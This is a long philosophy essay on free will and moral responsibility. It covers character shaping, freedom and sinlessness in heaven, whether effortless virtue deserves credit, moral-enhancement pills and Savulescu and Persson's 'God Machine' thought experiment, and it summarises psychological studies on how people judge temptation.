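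Talbott, however, sets limits on such shaping. He holds that people in a deterministic universe can be free only if they can deliberate rationally, and he leaves open whether they can. He points out that even Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, thinks a superhuman intelligence that determined our future could easily control us and would undermine our autonomy. Dennett thinks the past does not control us in this way, because nothing in it foresees and plans what we do.

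Morriston, however, sees no difference between having a maker and not having one. He imagines two groups of people who are naturally unable to choose evil. Something outside them, such as a benevolent God or a fortunate upbringing, made the "alphas" good, while the "betas" just came into existence that way. Morriston thinks it would be absurd to praise the betas and not the alphas. Timpe agrees that we should treat the groups alike, but thinks neither consists of moral agents. Wolf's view implies that members of both groups could be responsible, provided they understand why their actions are good.

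### When the shaper is mistaken

Now suppose the shaper is wrong about what is good. It believes officials owe favours to their friends, and alters the official accordingly. She approves a friend's unsafe building and cannot see why anyone would object. On the Reason View, she is in JoJo's position and is not responsible. Yet the shaper used the same method as before, and she feels as sure of herself as she did when she turned down bribes, so she could not discover by introspection that her values were wrong.

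So nobody could show that altered people were free in Wolf's sense just by studying how the alteration worked. They would also have to know whether the values it gave people were right. Wolf accepts that freedom is partly a moral question. She needs only the modest assumption that some values really are better than others, but anyone who rejects it can't use her view to distinguish the honest official from the one who favours her friends.

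Wolf's view has an odd result if the shaper is mostly right. The official described earlier turns down every bribe but also rejects an urgent hospital application over a box of chocolates. On Wolf's view, she is responsible for turning down the bribes, but not for the rejection if she was unable to see her mistake. She could therefore earn credit for what she does right without being blamed for mistakes she can't see.

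Talbott avoids this result by requiring less of a free agent. He thinks a Mafia boss who mistakenly judges it best to have a competitor killed might give the order freely, even if he could not have held back. The official who favours her friends might also be acting freely, provided her judgement was reasonable. But if people can act freely on mistaken judgements, a shaper does not make them freer just by giving them the right opinions.

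Augustine, Anselm, Aquinas and Kant all measured freedom by a standard they took to be correct, and Huxley stipulated that his great power was right. If Wolf is right, someone who can no longer depart from a correct standard has lost nothing worth having. But a fallible shaper can only take away people's ability to do what it *believes* is wrong, and where it is mistaken, that may include the ability to do right. If a shaper with a slaveowner's morals had made everyone in the American South of the 1850s unable to do what it thought wrong, nobody there could have hidden a runaway slave.

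## How people in heaven could be free and sinless

Christians have traditionally believed that people in heaven are free and cannot sin. In *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven*, Pawl and Timpe (2009) call this the traditional view of heaven. The people there are "the redeemed", sinners who accepted God's grace during their lives.

If people in heaven are both free and sinless, God will one day have the kind of world Mackie described. Anyone who defends God by appealing to free will then has to explain why God could not have started with it.

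Nagasawa, Oppy and Trakakis (2004), in *Salvation in Heaven?*, turn this into a dilemma. If the redeemed are free to choose between right and wrong, it is hard to see how God could guarantee that they never do wrong in heaven, since according to the free will defence not even he can guarantee this of people with that freedom. If they lack this freedom, the argument runs as follows.

1. There is no evil in heaven, and there could not be any.
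2. If people in heaven could choose between right and wrong, there could be evil there.
3. So people in heaven cannot choose between right and wrong.
4. Heaven contains the greatest goods.
5. So the greatest goods do not require the freedom to choose between right and wrong.
6. So God could have created the greatest goods without any evil.
7. That would have been better than creating them along with lesser goods and the evils of our universe.
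8. A perfect being would have chosen the better option, so no perfect being made our universe.

One objection to step 7 is that freedom on earth adds something valuable. Nagasawa and his co-authors reply that believers think the goods of heaven are incomparably greater than those of earth, so earthly goods can add almost nothing. Cushing, in *Evil, Freedom and Heaven*, compares God's choice to choosing between building the Taj Mahal and a slightly smaller Taj Mahal with a tin shed attached.

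But ugly scaffolding is acceptable if a palace can't be built without it. To defend earth's flaws in the same way, believers need to show that God could not have made heaven's inhabitants without earth.

### Solutions that give something up

The simplest solution is the compatibilist one, in which God gives people in heaven characters that always lead them to do right freely. But he could have done the same on earth, so this solution gives up the free will defence against the problem of evil. Pawl and Timpe acknowledge that this is a difficulty only for people who need that defence. A compatibilist with another answer to the problem of evil can still explain heaven this way.

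Another solution, taken by the philosopher John Donnelly, is to concede that the redeemed can sin. He thinks that anyone who did would face "eviction from Heaven". Augustine had already argued against this view. He imagined two people enjoying the same happiness, only one of whom is certain that it will last. The one who is certain is surely happier, so a heaven that people might lose cannot be the greatest happiness. This is a good argument against uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the redeemed must be unable to sin. If God told a woman that she would never sin, she could be certain of staying in heaven and still be able to sin.

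It would also be surprising if nobody ever sinned. Nagasawa and colleagues point out that, given what we know of human nature, a large group of people has almost no chance of behaving perfectly for a very long time. If someone has the same small chance of sinning every year, she will almost certainly sin eventually. This need not be so if that chance keeps falling. If it started at 1% and halved every year, she would have about a 98% chance of never sinning. But among a billion people like her, about 20 million would sin at some point.

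Matheson (2017), in *Tracing and heavenly freedom*, accepts that the redeemed can sin, and argues that it could happen because it happened before with Lucifer, who in Christian tradition was an angel in heaven before he rebelled. Kittle (2018), in *Some Problems of Heavenly Freedom*, replies that Christian theology distinguishes the state in which God first made his creatures from their final state, so a rebellion in the first doesn't show that one is possible in the second.

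A third solution lets the redeemed keep the ability to sin but has God keep them out of situations in which they would use it. God can do this if, as Plantinga's defence assumes, he knows what each person would freely do in each situation. Pawl and Timpe object with the example of Smith, a man prone to adultery. His wife knows exactly which circumstances would lead him to be unfaithful, and she makes sure he never encounters them. She does the same for every other sin. Smith never does wrong again, but he has not become a good man, any more than a coward becomes brave by staying away from the front line. In the same way, God's arrangement would make the redeemed behave well without making them perfect, which heaven is supposed to do.

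It also raises the question of why God doesn't manage temptations like this on earth. Plantinga's defence offers a partial answer, since even a person with transworld depravity might do one wrong thing on earth and then behave perfectly for ever. God might therefore be able to arrange a faultless heaven but not a faultless world. This is consistent, but it would explain only one lie or broken promise per person, and people do far worse.

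### Self-made characters

Sennett (1999), in *Is There Freedom in Heaven?*, tries to keep the free will defence while holding that people in heaven are both free and sinless. He relies on tracing, the idea that a now inevitable act can still be free if the agent's earlier free choices formed the character that led to it.

Pawl and Timpe illustrate the idea with a woman named Teresa, who has the chance to swindle a homeless shelter and spend the money on a luxurious holiday. She finds the idea so repugnant that she cannot bring herself to do it. Suppose that when she was younger she was sometimes tempted to cheat, and nothing settled in advance whether she would. She chose honesty, and after enough such choices it became a habit and then part of her character. Her character now makes it certain that she will not steal from the shelter. According to Sennett, she still refrains freely, because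 her own choices formed that character.

Sennett calls an act "proximately determined" if the laws of nature and the state of the world immediately beforehand ensure it. The act is "remotely determined" if the laws and the state of the world at every earlier time also ensure it. Teresa's honesty today is proximately but not remotely determined, because a century ago it was still open whether she would become honest.

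Sennett accepts the incompatibilist argument that our acts aren't up to us if they follow from the laws of nature and events before our birth. But he points out that this argument applies only to remotely determined acts. Teresa's honesty follows partly from things that were up to her.

On Sennett's view, people who act in character are free only if they formed that character. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the government manipulates people so that they want the lives it has planned for them. Sennett thinks these people are unfree, even though they act in character, because they did not form their characters. He would have to say the same of the official whom a shaper altered overnight.

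Sennett applies this to heaven, where he holds that the redeemed no longer make undetermined choices. Their characters determine everything they do, and they act freely because they formed those characters on earth. He suggests that freedom may be valuable because it gives people the power to become who they choose to be. The redeemed no longer use that power, but they still enjoy its results. Forming a character through undetermined choices requires that some of those choices could go wrong, so God could not have a free and sinless heaven without first risking evil somewhere else.

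Pawl and Timpe accept most of this but think Sennett gives up more freedom than he needs to. A person's character affects what she counts as a reason and how much weight she gives it. Pawl and Timpe say that neither of them could torture a child for a nickel, because they see no reason to do so. But a character that rules out every bad act can still leave a choice among good ones. One of the redeemed might choose between singing in the heavenly choir and playing the harp, or between praying for all her descendants and praying for one friend, and nothing need settle her choice in advance. The redeemed would then have innocent freedom in such choices, as well as the traced freedom with which they avoid sin.

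Pawl and Timpe agree that the redeemed lack what Plantinga calls significant freedom, but they don't think this matters. God lacks it too, and the free will defence requires only that people have it at some time in their existence.

They also argue that God could give everyone a perfect character now, but not while keeping us free. On their view, any creature that is free and unable to sin must once have been free and able to sin, since otherwise its character would be someone else's work. A created person who had always been both free and unable to sin is therefore a contradiction, and even an omnipotent God could not make one.

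The philosopher Michael Martin asked why God did not create a world that was heavenly from the start. Suppose the world had begun at some moment after the Last Judgement, with everyone already in heaven and exactly as they will be then. Pawl and Timpe answer that these people would look just like the redeemed but would not be free, because God would have determined their characters.

This answer fits Sennett's account better than Pawl and Timpe's own. The people in Martin's world could also make an undetermined choice between the choir and the harp, and would lack only a self-made character. Cushing raises much the same objection as Cowan, that God could have given everyone undetermined choices among good options from the beginning. Pawl and Timpe can still say that a self-made character is worth more than such choices, but then the choice between the choir and the harp does little to explain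 why God allowed evil.

### Whether Teresa still acts freely

Most philosophers accept tracing as an account of responsibility. A drunk driver who hits a child may have no control over it at that moment, but we still blame him because he decided to drink knowing what might happen.

It is less clear that he hits the child *freely*. Matheson thinks he doesn't, since we look back to his earlier decision because he lacks control when he hits the child. Likewise, if the redeemed cannot choose to sin, we may be able to credit them with avoiding it, but we can't say they avoid it freely.

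In *Heavenly freedom, derivative freedom, and the value of free choices*, Kittle considers the reply that Teresa, unlike a drunk driver, is sober, competent and doing exactly what she means to do. Kittle distinguishes between having a choice about what to do and skilfully carrying out a goal that is already settled. Teresa has only the second kind of control. So does Robyn, who has a phobia of rabbits that she has tried hard to overcome. When she sees a rabbit, she turns around, picks the best route and sprints away. She controls her running perfectly, yet nobody would hold her responsible for fleeing.

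A defender of Sennett will say that Teresa, unlike Robyn, chose her goal in the past. Kittle thinks this concedes the argument, because the difference between them then depends entirely on past choices. A man who told a lie eight years ago is still responsible for it, but he no longer controls it.

Kittle adds that if the drunk driver had fallen asleep before he reached the child, he would still be to blame, even though he wasn't doing anything at the time. Any account of tracing therefore has to explain how people can be responsible for things they aren't freely doing. That explanation will also cover Teresa, so we don't need to add that she acts freely.

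Kittle seems to be right about this, but it does less damage to the traditional view than one might expect. On that view, the redeemed are free and cannot sin, but they need not freely refrain from sinning. Kittle's 2018 article treats freedom in heaven and freely refraining from sin as separate problems, and separates both from the problem of how the redeemed can deserve praise. A woman who can choose between the choir and the harp is free in some of what she does. If she formed her own character, she may also deserve praise for never sinning, even if she can no longer choose to sin.

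Matheson has a second objection. He thinks freedom is valuable because it lets people make up their minds and later *change* them. If voters elected a party that then abolished elections, their freedom to vote for it would not have been worth much. In the same way, someone who used her freedom to make herself unable to sin would have destroyed what made that freedom valuable. Matheson concludes that the redeemed must still be able to sin.

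Kittle replies with the example of a woman who gives a kidney to a relative. She cannot take it back, and her decision would be less valuable if she had reserved the right to do so. Regular elections matter mainly because governments can turn out to be corrupt or incompetent, and heaven has no such dangers. Kittle's reply shows that Matheson's principle is too general. But most donors know roughly what they are giving up, and it is less clear that people on earth know what a perfect character would be like.

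### Whether the choices left in heaven are worth having

Pawl and Timpe argue that the redeemed would not be limited to trivial choices, even if they could choose only between good things. Some of these choices would be "morally relevant", meaning that one option is better than another although neither is wrong. Someone who picks the better option may even become a better person. A man who gave up drink last week and one who gave it up twenty years ago are both sober, but the second man's sobriety is much more firmly established. The redeemed might likewise become more firmly good for ever, although they already cannot lose their goodness.

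In *Heavenly Freedom and Two Models of Character Perfection*, Hartman (2021) doubts that perfect people could freely choose a better option over a worse one. If one option is clearly best, a perfect person has no alternative to taking it. If several options tie for best, she can choose among them, but none is better than the others.

The argument has trouble with choices that have no best option. Suppose one of the redeemed has a bottle of wine that gets better every day forever. Whenever she opens it for her friends, it would have been better to wait. Hartman answers that a finite mind can consider only a limited number of days, and a perfect person would pick the best of those or think a little longer. The argument's assumption that perfect people must always do the best thing they can think of is more doubtful. A woman who gives her friend a good present when she could have given a slightly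 better one doesn't seem to show a flaw in her character.

According to Kittle, W. S. Anglin suggests that people in heaven might forget things, so that a mathematician could choose to prove a beautiful theorem again and enjoy it as much as the first time. Hoque (2025), in *The Realm of Enhanced Agency*, proposes that because God wants to create as much good as possible, heaven would give people with bodies and good wills the greatest possible scope for action. Hoque borrows Kane's idea that a person develops by making undetermined choices when her motives conflict. In heaven the conflict would be among an enormous range of good things, and people would keep gaining new abilities as they chose.

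This makes heaven seem much more attractive than one where people only ever choose between trivial options, such as singing in the choir or playing the harp. But the better Hoque's heaven is, the harder it is to see why God would create anything else. Hoque holds that, if theism is true, our world must supply something that heaven needs. The most promising candidate is still a character that people have made for themselves, as Sennett proposed.

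### Who finishes the work

Hardly anyone dies with a perfect character. Nagasawa and colleagues find it unbelievable that anybody has ever died unable to make an evil choice, let alone become that way entirely through her own free choices. Sennett expected this objection and suggested that when we die, God supplies whatever our characters still lack. On this view, someone who has spent her life trying to become good has, in effect, given God permission to complete her character.

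Nagasawa and his co-authors reply that this gives up the whole solution. If people can act freely on traits that God gave them, he could have given everyone a full set of those traits at the start. They add that God doesn't need anyone's permission to change a character. He does have the power to change it without permission, but permission may still affect whether the resulting character is the person's own. For example, an alcoholic who asks for a drug to stop her drinking has some claim to her later sobriety that she would lack if a doctor had drugged her in secret.

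Implied permission is weaker than a request, however. As Kittle notes, it is hard to argue that someone gave it if she had made little progress by the time she died. She may also have had very little idea of what she would be like once God had finished changing her.

Pawl and Timpe prefer to appeal to purgatory, which in Catholic teaching is a state between death and heaven. They think of it as a place where people keep working on their characters until their characters are perfect. Hartman calls this the cooperative model, because God helps but people still make their own choices. On the unilateral model, God alone finishes perfecting people's characters, presumably in an instant.

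Hartman compares the two models using a woman named Jenny, who has a bad character, turns to God on her deathbed and dies soon afterwards. Hartman thinks that even if God perfects her at once, she does a little to make the character she has in heaven, because she freely accepted God's help, or at least stopped resisting it, and could foresee in outline that this would change her. She is like someone who takes a pill that she knows will make her virtuous. Besides, nobody becomes good without help. People who acquire virtues in the ordinary way owe much of them to parents, teachers and friends.

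So Jenny could have some traced freedom in heaven on either model. But on the unilateral model, she would have much less of it than Tammy, a woman who worked at becoming good throughout a long life. On the cooperative model, Jenny could make up the difference in purgatory. Hartman concludes that God has a reason to prefer cooperation, because it would give everyone a larger share in making the character they act from.

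Cooperation may also preserve Jenny's identity. If she took part in a gradual change, there would be less doubt about whether she was still the same person than if God replaced most of her beliefs, feelings and desires in a moment.

On the unilateral model, God completes Jenny's character himself, so she is safe from the moment she dies. People in purgatory can still choose wrongly, so they might turn away from God or never become perfect, a risk Hartman admits. A believer could combine the models, with purgatory for most people and direct help for those who need it. But God could guarantee that everyone became perfect only by being willing to step in, and whenever he did, the person would have done less to form her own character.

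### Why earth was needed

All of this assumes that it matters a great deal who formed a person's character. Cushing tests the assumption by imagining two women who arrive in heaven at the same moment. Eartha formed her own character during a life on earth. God has just created Celeste, who by coincidence has an identical character and the same apparent memories. Both adore God for the same reasons. On Sennett's view, Eartha's love is free and immensely valuable, while Celeste's is not free. Yet nobody could tell them apart by examining them, and neither woman knows which she is. Cushing finds it hard to believe that the difference could be so important.

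Nagasawa and colleagues argue from the principle that an exact duplicate of any creature capable of free action must also be capable of it. They say it would be very strange to deny this of a baby's duplicate. Sennett can agree, because the duplicate could grow up and make undetermined choices of its own. But Celeste's character was already complete when she came into existence.

History does sometimes make a difference, as it seems to between Chuck, who made himself cruel, and Sally, whom psychologists made cruel overnight. But Celeste had no earlier character to lose, which makes her more like Ernie, whom a goddess designed. Her case is less clear than his because, unlike him, she had no childhood. Even if Eartha deserves more credit than Celeste, the extra credit may not be worth all the suffering that came with it.

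It is also doubtful how far people on earth shape their own characters. Cushing describes two men, Clay and Rock, who each perform the same generous act. Clay's character is malleable, so the act starts to change him, but Rock's is so rigid that he is just as selfish the next day. Neither man chose how malleable to be. If only Clay ends up with a character fit for heaven, he owes this partly to luck, or to God. Purgatory might give Rock more time, but it would help only if God also made him easier to change.

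Children who die in infancy are the hardest case because they have made no choices. If God perfects them himself, they are in Celeste's position, and heaven contains many people who lack the freedom that earth was supposed to provide. Hartman mentions Timpe's suggestion that such children might first go to limbo, where they could develop, have their first chances to accept or resist God's grace, and form their own characters before entering heaven.

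But if children who die young can do that in limbo, nobody needs earth to do it. A defender can say that limbo would have to allow wrong choices too, so God still couldn't have made everyone perfect from the start. That is a reason to have a place where people can go wrong, but the place need not include child murder and famine. If limbo is safer than earth, God could have started everyone there. The defender might answer that choices matter less where nobody can do much harm, but then the children who grow up in limbo miss something of great value because they died young.

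## Whether goodness that costs no effort deserves credit

Teresa no longer has to try to be honest, because stealing from the homeless shelter repels her. Many people think that effort matters in its own right, and that someone who has to fight temptation deserves more credit than someone who never feels any. If they are right, the people in Mackie's faultless world might be free and still deserve little credit for their good conduct.

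Philosophers call the credit an agent deserves for a right act the act's moral worth. A right act can have no moral worth, as when a man returns a lost dog only for the reward. He does the right thing but deserves no credit for it.

### Kant's philanthropist

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes a man who loves helping people because their happiness pleases him, not because he wants thanks or status. Kant says that his help is amiable and in line with duty but has no true moral worth. It deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". Then grief overwhelms the man, and other people's suffering no longer touches him. He is still able to help, and he overcomes his numbness to do so purely because it is his duty. Kant says that his help now has moral worth for the first time. Kant also imagines a man who is cold by temperament and helps from duty alone, and says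 that this gives him a far higher worth than a good-natured temperament could.

The poet Friedrich Schiller mocked the idea that people deserve no moral credit for good deeds they enjoy. In his verses, a man who enjoys helping his friends worries that this means he isn't virtuous. He is told to try to despise them, and then do with disgust what duty commands.

Schiller's joke assumes that Kant thought helping was better when it was unpleasant, which Kant doesn't quite say. Kant's point is partly that it is hard to tell what moves people when duty and inclination agree. A shopkeeper who charges a child the same as anyone else may be honest on principle, but fair prices are also good for business. When the philanthropist has lost his sympathy and still helps, we can be sure that duty moves him. He might have acted from duty before, too, while enjoying it.

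The American philosopher Barbara Herman developed another reading, in which Kant objects that sympathy produces right acts only by luck. Kant calls conformity to the moral law "contingent and precarious" when it comes from a motive other than the law itself, because that motive will often lead to wrong acts as well. In Herman's example, a man sees a stranger struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night. Sympathy moves him to help the stranger, who is stealing a work of art.

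This reading fits the text well and makes Kant more plausible, but reliability can't be all he wanted. Suppose a shaper gave the philanthropist a sympathy that survived grief and never moved him to help a thief, so that he helped whenever he ought to. Kant would presumably still withhold esteem, because he thought a morally good act must be done *for the sake of* the moral law, and this man would only be doing what he liked.

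### When difficulty shows virtue

Aristotle would have ranked the cheerful philanthropist higher. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that nobody would call a man just if he did not enjoy acting justly. He places the virtuous person above the merely self-controlled one, who does right despite a contrary desire. Suppose two treasurers look after a charity's cash. One never thinks of taking any, while the other is tempted every day but resists. Aristotle approves of the second man's principles, but in a passage that Berman and Small (2018) quote in *Discipline and Desire*, he says that something in such people's nature also fights against those principles.

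Still, difficulty sometimes seems to add credit. In her 1978 essay *Virtues and Vices*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot explained that this depends on why the act is difficult. If the second treasurer struggles to leave the money alone because he is desperately poor, his circumstances call for more honesty than most people ever need, and he shows that he has it. If he struggles because he is greedy and doesn't much mind stealing, the difficulty shows that he is not fully honest.

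Foot applied this distinction to Kant's example. Grief makes it hard for anyone to attend to other people's troubles, so a man who helps in spite of it shows great charity. But she thought sympathy is part of charity, so someone who finds helping hard because he lacks sympathy is missing some of the virtue. She thought the sympathetic person shows more virtue than someone who helps from duty, though she did not look down on people who help from duty.

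This seems right about who has the better character, but it may not settle who deserves more credit, since nobody chooses to be born cold. A cold man who trains himself to help as much as a warm one has had to work harder, and we could admire him for that while preferring the warm one as a friend.

Aquinas went further than Aristotle and held that a virtue can earn more praise when it makes good acts inevitable. He was defending religious vows against critics who said that an act deserves less praise if a vow makes it necessary. In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, he replies that constraint reduces praise because it goes against a person's will, but necessity that comes from her own inclination increases praise. The more perfect a virtue is, the more strongly it inclines the will towards good acts and the less likely the person is to swerve from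 them. In the blessed in heaven, this inclination becomes a kind of necessity, and their acts are still just as good.

Aquinas thought that a monk who vows to fast deserves extra praise because he has both resolved to fast and taken steps to stop himself from failing. In his view, that first resolve makes the monk's later fasts praiseworthy even when he doesn't feel like fasting.

Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt (2019), in *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement*, give a similar role to commitment. They describe two men who hate training and both finish a marathon in 2 hours 58 minutes. Jacek forces himself to train, while Maurice takes a drug that makes training less of a burden. On a "no pain, no praise" view, Jacek deserves more credit. Maslen and her co-authors think praise depends on how strongly and voluntarily someone commits himself to a goal, how valuable the goal is, and how much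 he sacrifices for it, whether in effort, time, money or anything else.

They agree that Maurice deserves less credit than Jacek if everything else is equal. But he might deserve as much if he gave up more in other ways, or if taking the drug strengthened his commitment. They also point out that a performance can look effortless because of years of practice, as when Usain Bolt smiled at the cameras while winning an Olympic final. On their account, Teresa could deserve a great deal of credit for honesty that now takes her no effort.

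### Acting for the reasons that make an act right

Some recent philosophers, including Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits, base moral worth on neither effort nor a sense of duty. For Markovits, an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the very reasons that make it right. Feeding a hungry man, for example, is right because he is hungry. Kant's cheerful philanthropist helps people because they need help, so he deserves credit. His enjoyment doesn't count against him, though it would if that were his only reason for helping. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices for the sake of his profits, deserves no credit, because profit is not what makes fair prices right.

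Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing, so he thinks he is doing wrong. Arpaly gives him credit anyway, because he is moved by seeing Jim as a person like himself, even though he couldn't put this into words. Kant would apparently have to give Huck no credit, since he isn't acting from duty.

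Arpaly can also explain why effort seems to matter. She thinks people deserve more credit the more deeply they care about what is morally important. A man who helps even when he is deep in grief probably cares more than one who helps only when he is in a good mood. Effort would then be evidence of how much a person cares, but someone who finds helping easy might care just as much.

Paulina Sliwa has objected that on this view people can earn credit for doing right by accident. Huck doesn't know that freeing Jim is right, so it seems lucky that his feelings led him to do it. Sliwa thinks that an act has moral worth only if the agent knows it is right. Markovits had already argued that some luck is harmless. In her example, a fanatical dog-lover deserves credit for risking his life to rescue strangers, even though he would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him.

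This example doesn't fully answer Sliwa, because the dog-lover presumably knows that saving lives is right, whereas Huck believes that freeing Jim is wrong. But Huck decides to help Jim even though he expects to go to hell for it, and it is hard to believe that he deserves no credit.

### Virtue acquired overnight

In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2025) imagine two women, Alison and Beth, who lose their tempers, hold petty grudges, and cheat on their taxes and their partners. Both want to become better people. Alison spends years practising altruism and reflecting on how she lives. Beth can't be bothered to do that and takes a pill, which instantly gives her the same beliefs, attitudes and dispositions that Alison ends up with, just as stable and deeply rooted.

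Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn their trade by building. This suggests that Beth isn't really virtuous. But his conditions for acting virtuously concern only the agent's present state. She must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm character. Beth meets all three. Habituation might therefore be only the way humans normally acquire virtue, not part of what virtue is.

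Experience is a bigger obstacle. Aristotle observed that young people can be good at geometry but not practically wise, because wisdom requires familiarity with particular situations, which takes time. Beth's pill would have to give her the judgement that Alison acquired from years of dealing with people, and it is not obvious that anything could do this without giving her false memories.

Aquinas explicitly allowed for virtue without practice. He thought that God "infuses" some virtues into people, who need do nothing to acquire them but must consent. Beth consented to her pill, whereas the official whom a shaper altered overnight did not. Aquinas also thought that a person might find an infused virtue hard to exercise at first, because her old habits could still pull the other way. If the official's new honesty were like this, she would have it from the first morning and still find the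 envelope tempting. (He was writing about grace, of course, and didn't suggest that anyone but God could do this.)

Arpaly's and Markovits's view is the most favourable to Beth, because it bases credit only on why she acts now. If she pays her taxes because other people would otherwise have to make up the difference, she deserves as much credit for paying as Alison does. The official would also deserve credit, provided she returned the money because selling building permits puts lives at risk, but she would deserve none if the shaper had merely given her an aversion to envelopes.

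But if credit depends only on present motives, blame must too. Sally, whom psychologists made cruel while she slept, would then be as much to blame for killing her neighbour as Chuck, who has the same motives, is for his murders. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to add a condition about how people acquired their motives, which might also mean that the official deserves no credit.

Even if Alison and Beth now deserve equal credit for paying their taxes, one could say that only Alison achieved anything by becoming better. Gordon and colleagues examine the argument that a moral achievement is valuable or praiseworthy only if it depends substantially on a person's own effort and ability, which an enhancer such as Beth's pill replaces. They think this argument probably succeeds against magic pills, but not against drugs or technologies that only help people do the work themselves.

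They consider a treatment that makes a man less quick to anger. He deserves little credit for being calmer, except for deciding to do something about his temper. But he can now stop and think about how he treats people, and if that leads him to improve in other ways, he may deserve credit for those improvements.

Douglas (2018), in *Enhancement and desert*, is more sceptical that success achieved through enhancement deserves less. He considers three arguments for this view and finds that each works only in special circumstances or relies on assumptions that make its conclusion much less interesting.

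Other people also suffered mistreatment while Alison slowly improved. Gordon and colleagues suggest that nobody should have to. Her partner might well have preferred that she take the pill.

### Whether people admire the struggle

Psychologists have tested whether people give more credit to someone who overcomes temptation or to someone who never feels it, and their early results conflicted. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom reported in *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (2016) that young children and adults disagree. In their first experiment, 65 children aged three to five and 61 adults heard about two children who each kept a promise to do a chore. One found it easy, and the other badly wanted to break the promise. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity*, 78% of the children gave a prize to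 the character who wasn't tempted, but 69% of the adults gave it to the one who was.

Berman and Small found that whether adults give more credit to a person who resists temptation or to one who feels none depends on the temptation. They asked 154 people to compare pairs of characters who made the same good choice, on a scale from −4 (the untempted one is much more virtuous) to 4 (the tempted one is). When the temptation was to eat cake, skip the gym or watch television instead of writing an essay, the average was 0.38, slightly in favour of the tempted character. When it was to steal office scissors, sleep with a prostitute or refuse a kidney to a sibling, the average was −0.86, in favour of the untempted one. The seriousness of the consequences doesn't explain this, since the person tempted by cake had diabetes, and participants thought eating it would do more harm than stealing the scissors.

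McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues (2024) found, in *Most people do not "value the struggle"*, that most people favour a character who is never tempted to act immorally over one who overcomes the temptation. They tried to make the opposite result more likely by basing their scenarios on stories from other people, whom they had asked to invent cases where overcoming temptation would look better than never having it. Of the 350 people who judged the first set of scenarios, 72% favoured the untempted characters when they had to choose one, and 75% did so on a scale that allowed ties. In a second study, with 225 people, the figures were 78% when giving in would have hurt strangers and 81% when it would have hurt friends or family. No scenario led most people to prefer the character who struggled.

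*Temptation and Virtue* (2025) tested several explanations for why Starmans and Bloom's adults disagreed. The characters' age made no difference. In one study, 93 people read about characters who resisted temptations such as watching football when they had work to do. At least three quarters gave the tempted character more praise, whether the characters were children or adults. The reason a character felt no temptation mattered somewhat. Starmans and Bloom's untempted girl didn't like playing outside, so she gave up nothing by tidying her toys. When the stories left out such dislikes, the share of people who gave more praise to the tempted character fell from 63% to 53%.

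The kind of temptation probably explains most of the rest. Breaking a promise to tidy up is wrong, but a child who would rather play outside doesn't wish anyone harm. In the last study, with 310 people, when giving in to the temptation would have hurt someone, about 52% gave more praise to the untempted character and 21% gave more to the one who struggled. For other temptations, 22% gave more praise to the untempted character and 41% to the one who struggled.

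These differences are small compared with the effect of what people do. In another of the studies, with 141 people, choosing badly lowered a character's moral rating by almost three points on a seven-point scale. Among characters who chose well, feeling conflicted changed the rating by only about a tenth of a point, which was not statistically significant.

The results fit Foot's distinction quite well. Wanting to steal or betray someone suggests a lack of virtue, while wanting cake doesn't. But participants in most of these studies judged who was more virtuous or more moral, and a person could think the untempted treasurer has a better character and still give the tempted one more credit for his effort.

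Berman and Small also studied how people judge someone who has changed. They told 217 students about Kevin, who turned down either a dessert while on a diet or a sexual advance from his wife's sister. Depending on the version, Kevin had always found the offer tempting, had never found it tempting, or had once found it tempting but had since brought his urges under control. The table gives his average virtue ratings on a scale from 1 to 9.

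| What Kevin turned down | Still tempted | Never tempted | Formerly tempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dessert | 6.61 | 5.11 | 6.21 |
| His wife's sister | 5.62 | 6.68 | 5.76 |

The students gave Kevin credit for overcoming his love of desserts, but hardly any for overcoming his desire for his wife's sister. One reason may be that they didn't trust the change, since they thought he was more likely to cheat on his wife in future if he had ever felt tempted. A shaper who could guarantee the official's honesty would remove this reason for doubt, though people might still hold her old greed against her.

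People also care about how someone became good. In experiments, they gave people less praise for good acts if those people had improved themselves through biomedical treatment rather than self-education, mainly because they thought the treatment took less effort. Similarly, Scott and Landy (2023), in *Good people don't need medication*, found that people see medication in general as an easy way out that shows a lack of willpower, and so of moral character, which makes them less keen to take it.

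Surprisingly, then, Cova's participants praised a man designed by a goddess to return a lost wallet almost exactly as much as a man nobody had designed. Perhaps this is because Beth could have done the work and chose not to, while the designed man never had that choice. If so, the public might give more credit to the official, whom a shaper altered without asking, than to Beth, even though she wanted to be better.

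## Blocking wicked choices: the God Machine and the freedom to fall

Mackie suggested that God could leave people free to will rightly and step in only when they began to will wrongly. Some believers say God could do this but always refrains. If a wholly good God lets a wrong choice stand, Mackie argued, the value of its freedom must outweigh its wrongness, and then the choice isn't really evil, which is not how theists normally talk about sin.

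Mackie's last step is too quick, since something can be bad and still worth putting up with, as the free will defence holds. Douglas (2013), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, points out that a similar thought might count against human attempts to make people morally better. If the freedom to do evil is worth having despite the evil it allows, perhaps we shouldn't take it away from one another either.

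### How the machine works

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined a computer that would intervene to block wicked choices.

1. The God Machine monitors all the mental states of every human being.
2. It does nothing while people deliberate about ordinary matters, even if they decide on a minor wrong such as petty theft.
3. It detects when someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, or has just decided to.
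4. Within nanoseconds it alters that person's mental state, so that he changes his mind or forgets the whole idea.
5. He notices nothing.

Suppose a man is about to poison his business partner, and the God Machine removes his desire to do it. As far as he can tell, he has simply thought better of it. The machine hasn't made him any kinder. He may hate his partner just as much tomorrow, and then it will have to stop him again. It ignores lesser wrongs, so it would probably never stop an official who takes bribes for building permits. Its inventors set the threshold this high because they think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse.

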